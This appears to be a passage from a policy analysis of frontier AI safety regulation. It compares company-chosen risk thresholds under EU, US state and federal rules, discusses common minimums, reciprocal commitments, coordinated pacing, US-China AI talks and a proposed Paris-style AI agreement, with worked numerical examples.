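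| Rule | What it fixes | What the company chooses | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Measurable thresholds for each systemic risk, with reasons and a safety margin | The level of each threshold | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework and a duty to follow it | Thresholds and safeguards | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | Thresholds and safeguards | The attorney general and a new state office |
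| Illinois's SB 315 | A framework and audits | Thresholds and safeguards | Auditors and the state |
| Federal draft of June 2026 | A published framework, audits every six months and disclosure before each release | Thresholds and safeguards | Licensed auditors and an office in the Commerce Department |
| White House accord | Four layers of control | Thresholds, safeguards, tests and auditor | The company's own team, auditor and board |

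### Complying without reducing the risk

A company can follow all of these rules and remain dangerous. In the earlier example of 100,000 attacks a year, a company that sets its threshold at a 4% success rate can add up to $2 billion of damage without exceeding it, and one that sets it at 10% can add up to $8 billion. An auditor who checks each company against its own framework will pass both if they comply.

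Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's wording is weak because the auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended" (text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), and the company decides what it intends. None of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company would have to withhold a model, so in this respect the accord is less demanding than the Seoul commitments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor or single method of testing, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

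A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks can also encourage them to promise less. Players in Del Ponte and colleagues' experiment promised less when they faced fines.

Requiring numbers doesn't solve the problem either. In 2025, xAI's framework was unusual in having numerical thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Suppose a model just misses that standard, so that each restricted question has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer. Someone who asks twenty of them will get at least one answer about two times in three:

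1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The institute found that xAI had not tied the threshold to any particular attack or safeguard. As a result, nobody could tell how much risk remained when the company met the threshold, even though anyone could measure whether it had. The institute also found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it arrived at its thresholds, which is the kind of justification the EU's code calls for.

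The American laws' definition of a catastrophe also leaves out harm that adds up over many smaller incidents. California's law counts only the damage from a single incident. If a model helps criminals carry out 10,000 attacks that cost 1 million dollars each, the attacks do 10 billion dollars of damage in total, but none of them is legally a catastrophe.

These laws still do some good. A company subject to SB 53 may weaken its framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons, so outsiders can see the change and object. The audits would also give a gap assessor some of the missing evidence. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Leadership Now Project, a group of American business leaders, wants Congress to go further and let the government halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. A regulator with that power would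 have to set its own threshold for which risks are catastrophic enough.

### Fixing the thresholds as well

A common floor also sets a minimum threshold. Anterola and colleagues argue that companies can now compete by being vague, since a company with a lax threshold that nobody can check can claim to meet much the same commitments as its rivals. With a shared minimum threshold and a shared test, auditors could start comparing companies before any government has the power to enforce the floor.

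A common minimum based on what companies already promise can be only as demanding as the promises they share. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues concluded that a common cyber threshold was possible at about the level of OpenAI's "High" category, but not at the "Critical" level, because neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic had an equivalent to "Critical". A negotiated minimum may therefore leave out the most dangerous abilities.

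In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) proposes that a regulator set the thresholds. The rules would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the regulator could add models above 10^24 that looked unusually risky. Each model would go into one of four levels according to its abilities. For AI that works without supervision, a model reaches the third level if it can replace an entry-level researcher at an AI company, and the fourth if it can fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. One such ability is enough to put a model in the higher level. A company could release a third-level model only with safeguards that bring the risk down to "medium", and would have to stop developing a fourth-level model until it had suitable safeguards.

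The levels are clearer than phrases such as "significant uplift", which Ayobami criticises in Meta's framework. But someone still has to decide whether safeguards have reduced the risk to "medium", so the vague judgement is now about the safeguards rather than the model.

Ayobami's better idea comes from banking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks designed their own tests of how they would cope with a bad economy. A 2010 law led the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to write standard scenarios, ranging from an ordinary year to a severe recession. Each bank had to use these scenarios but could calculate its losses with its own model.

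An AI regulator could do the same by describing a group of criminals, their budget and the hospitals they want to attack, and requiring every developer to estimate how often the group would succeed using that developer's model. The estimates would be much easier to compare than today's frameworks. A company could still choose an estimation method that makes its model look safer, so the regulator would need to repeat some of the calculations, as the Federal Reserve does for the largest banks.

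### When careful companies relax to the minimum

A floor can make careful companies less careful. Suppose three careful developers each cause 1 billion dollars of expected harm a year and two careless ones each cause 5 billion. The total is 13 billion, and the government's limit is 10 billion. If a floor allows each developer at most 3 billion and the careful ones don't change, the total falls to 9 billion:

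3 × 1 billion + 2 × 3 billion = 9 billion dollars a year

If the careful developers relax to the minimum, it rises to 15 billion:

5 × 3 billion = 15 billion dollars a year

The lax floor then does more harm than having no floor. A stricter floor that allows each developer 2 billion would keep the total within the limit in either case, at 7 or 10 billion.

Careful companies might take fewer precautions because customers and investors treat compliance with the minimum as proof of safety, so extra precautions cost money and earn nothing. A shared test works against this by letting a company show that it exceeds the minimum. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether customers care about safety beyond the minimum.

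### When a national law limits what states can require

Legislators can also deliberately make a common minimum the most that states may require. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Companies could still have chosen to do more.

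On 19 November, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes a federal minimum that states can exceed more likely than a federal limit that they cannot, although President Trump could veto the bill.

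The technology industry's main objection is cost. At a debate that Keith covered, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued that differing state rules burden small businesses most. This argument is weaker for the FRONTIER Act than for AI laws in general, because the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to an earlier plan to block state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

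A federal minimum can leave courts with an awkward comparison between state and federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who decides whether a state law is "more protective". If federal law required yearly audits and incident reports within 15 days, while a state required reports within 24 hours but no audits, the state law would be stricter on reporting but weaker on audits. A court could apply the stricter part of each law, but only if Congress provided for it.

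States may also weaken their laws without being overruled. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The new law mainly requires companies to give people notice, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center says it drops many testing requirements.

### "I will if you will"

A common minimum stops companies from doing too little, but it gives them no reason to do more. Reciprocal commitments are meant to provide that reason, because each party promises to do more if the others do too.

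In climate policy, the physicist David MacKay, the economist Peter Cramton and others have argued for this under the slogan "I will if you will". In their view, negotiators went wrong by asking each country what it would do alone. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so it offers little. If negotiators instead ask what each country would do if all the others did the same, it can weigh its own cost against the benefit of everyone's cuts.

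The same reasoning works for AI developers. Suppose that cutting expected harm by 1 billion dollars costs a developer 400 million, and that every such cut is worth 200 million to each of five developers because the public becomes less hostile to AI. Acting alone, a developer loses money:

200 million − 400 million = −200 million dollars

If all five make the cut, each gains:

5 × 200 million − 400 million = 600 million dollars

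A developer would do better still if the other four cut and it didn't, since it would gain 800 million dollars without spending anything. The condition is meant to remove this option. If the five agree that everyone will cut as much as the lowest bidder offers, a developer that bids low reduces everyone's cuts as well as its own, so it does best to bid the amount it wants all five to cut.

The rule gives a lot of power to whoever gains least from the cuts. Suppose W gains only 50 million dollars from each cut. It would lose 150 million if all five made a cut, so it bids nothing, and nobody cuts anything. The other four could go ahead without W and gain 400 million each. They would do better to pay W 100 million each to join, which would leave them with 500 million each. W would then gain 250 million, rather than the 200 million it would get by staying out. In climate policy, payments like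 these would go to poorer countries, but among AI companies they could reward the most careless one, which its rivals and the public might find hard to accept.

### Conditions that no one triggers

Reciprocal promises can also fail when everyone is willing to keep them. Suppose developer V will hold back a dangerous model whatever the others do, X will do so if at least one other company does, Y if two do, Z if three do and W if all four do. V goes first, X follows, and soon all five are holding back. But if V decides to wait for one other company, no company holds back its model. All five conditions would still be met if everyone acted together, but each company continues because it sees its rivals continuing.

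An intermediary could solve this by collecting the conditions privately and announcing when enough companies have agreed. Similarly, treaties often take effect only once a certain number of countries have ratified them.

The companies must also be able to tell whether a condition has been met. Anthropic's duties that depend on its competitors require clear or strong evidence about them, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. A promise to test as thoroughly as a competitor means little if the two companies use different tests. A common minimum would help by giving companies shared measurements on which to base their promises.

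### Coordinating the pace of development

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) combines a voluntary pledge with a call for reciprocal ones. It proposes putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. This is a small success for reciprocity, though admitting evaluators demands much less of a company than delaying a model.

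Coordinating the pace is harder, but a company might prefer it to pausing alone. Suppose two American companies are one month apart and the nearest foreign rival is six months behind the leader. If the leader alone pauses for three months, it falls two months behind the other American company. If both pause, their order stays the same and both remain ahead of the foreign rival. A second joint pause of three months would eliminate the leader's remaining lead over the foreign rival, so a longer slowdown would have to include that rival.

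Companies that agree among themselves to release products later may also break competition law, so they would probably need a government's approval. The American government seems reluctant to give up any of the country's lead over China. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American laboratories' advantage the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

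### The talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls it the AI Dialogue, but both governments say its purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". That doesn't oblige either country to restrain its companies.

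Presidents Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would introduce "some joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has said what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

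The most definite promise is to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said that the presidents had agreed to this, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. The promise's scope is also unclear, because Bessent referred in one sentence to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would break a promise covering any military decision, but perhaps not one covering only major actions.

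Even a precise version would be easy to satisfy on paper. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns in the same VOA report that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves a strike two seconds after a computer suggests it still counts as "involved", and neither country can see how long the other's officers take to decide.

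The incident channel may be more useful than the promise. If each side learns of the other's accidents and near misses, it will know better which precautions to ask for and will have some of the evidence that a conditional commitment needs. But there is still little trust between the governments. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Chinese ministries objected. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

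### A Paris Agreement for AI

Other proposals would include many more countries. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio proposes an AI agreement with the voluntary commitments, regular updates and wide membership of the Paris Agreement. She would add the testing, limits and verification used in nuclear agreements, because governments competing over AI do not trust one another.

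Palacio's proposed agreement would set common definitions of the most advanced models, thresholds for closer scrutiny and standards for evaluation, and would make incident reporting compulsory. Independent testers would examine models that could endanger cybersecurity, biological safety or critical infrastructure. Technical bodies would review the rules as AI improves, and political bodies would impose consequences on members that ignored their commitments. Companies as well as governments would have responsibilities. Palacio insists that developing countries and "middle powers" have a say, and that the agreement not be an alliance against China.

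The design deals with two weaknesses of the climate agreement, since countries would measure their commitments in the same way and somebody could act when a country broke one. But Palacio wants wide membership, and penalties could deter some countries from joining her version unless those that stayed out lost something valuable, such as access to advanced chips. The United States would be especially hard to persuade. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

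Verification would be difficult too. Palacio acknowledges that AI's output is hard to check and that abilities spread easily once they are in software. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but an evaluator who tests a model this month may know little about what it can do next month with better tools.

Palacio does not propose an AI equivalent of the 2°C goal, so countries could meet every few years, find that they had all strengthened their commitments, and still not know whether the total risk was acceptable.
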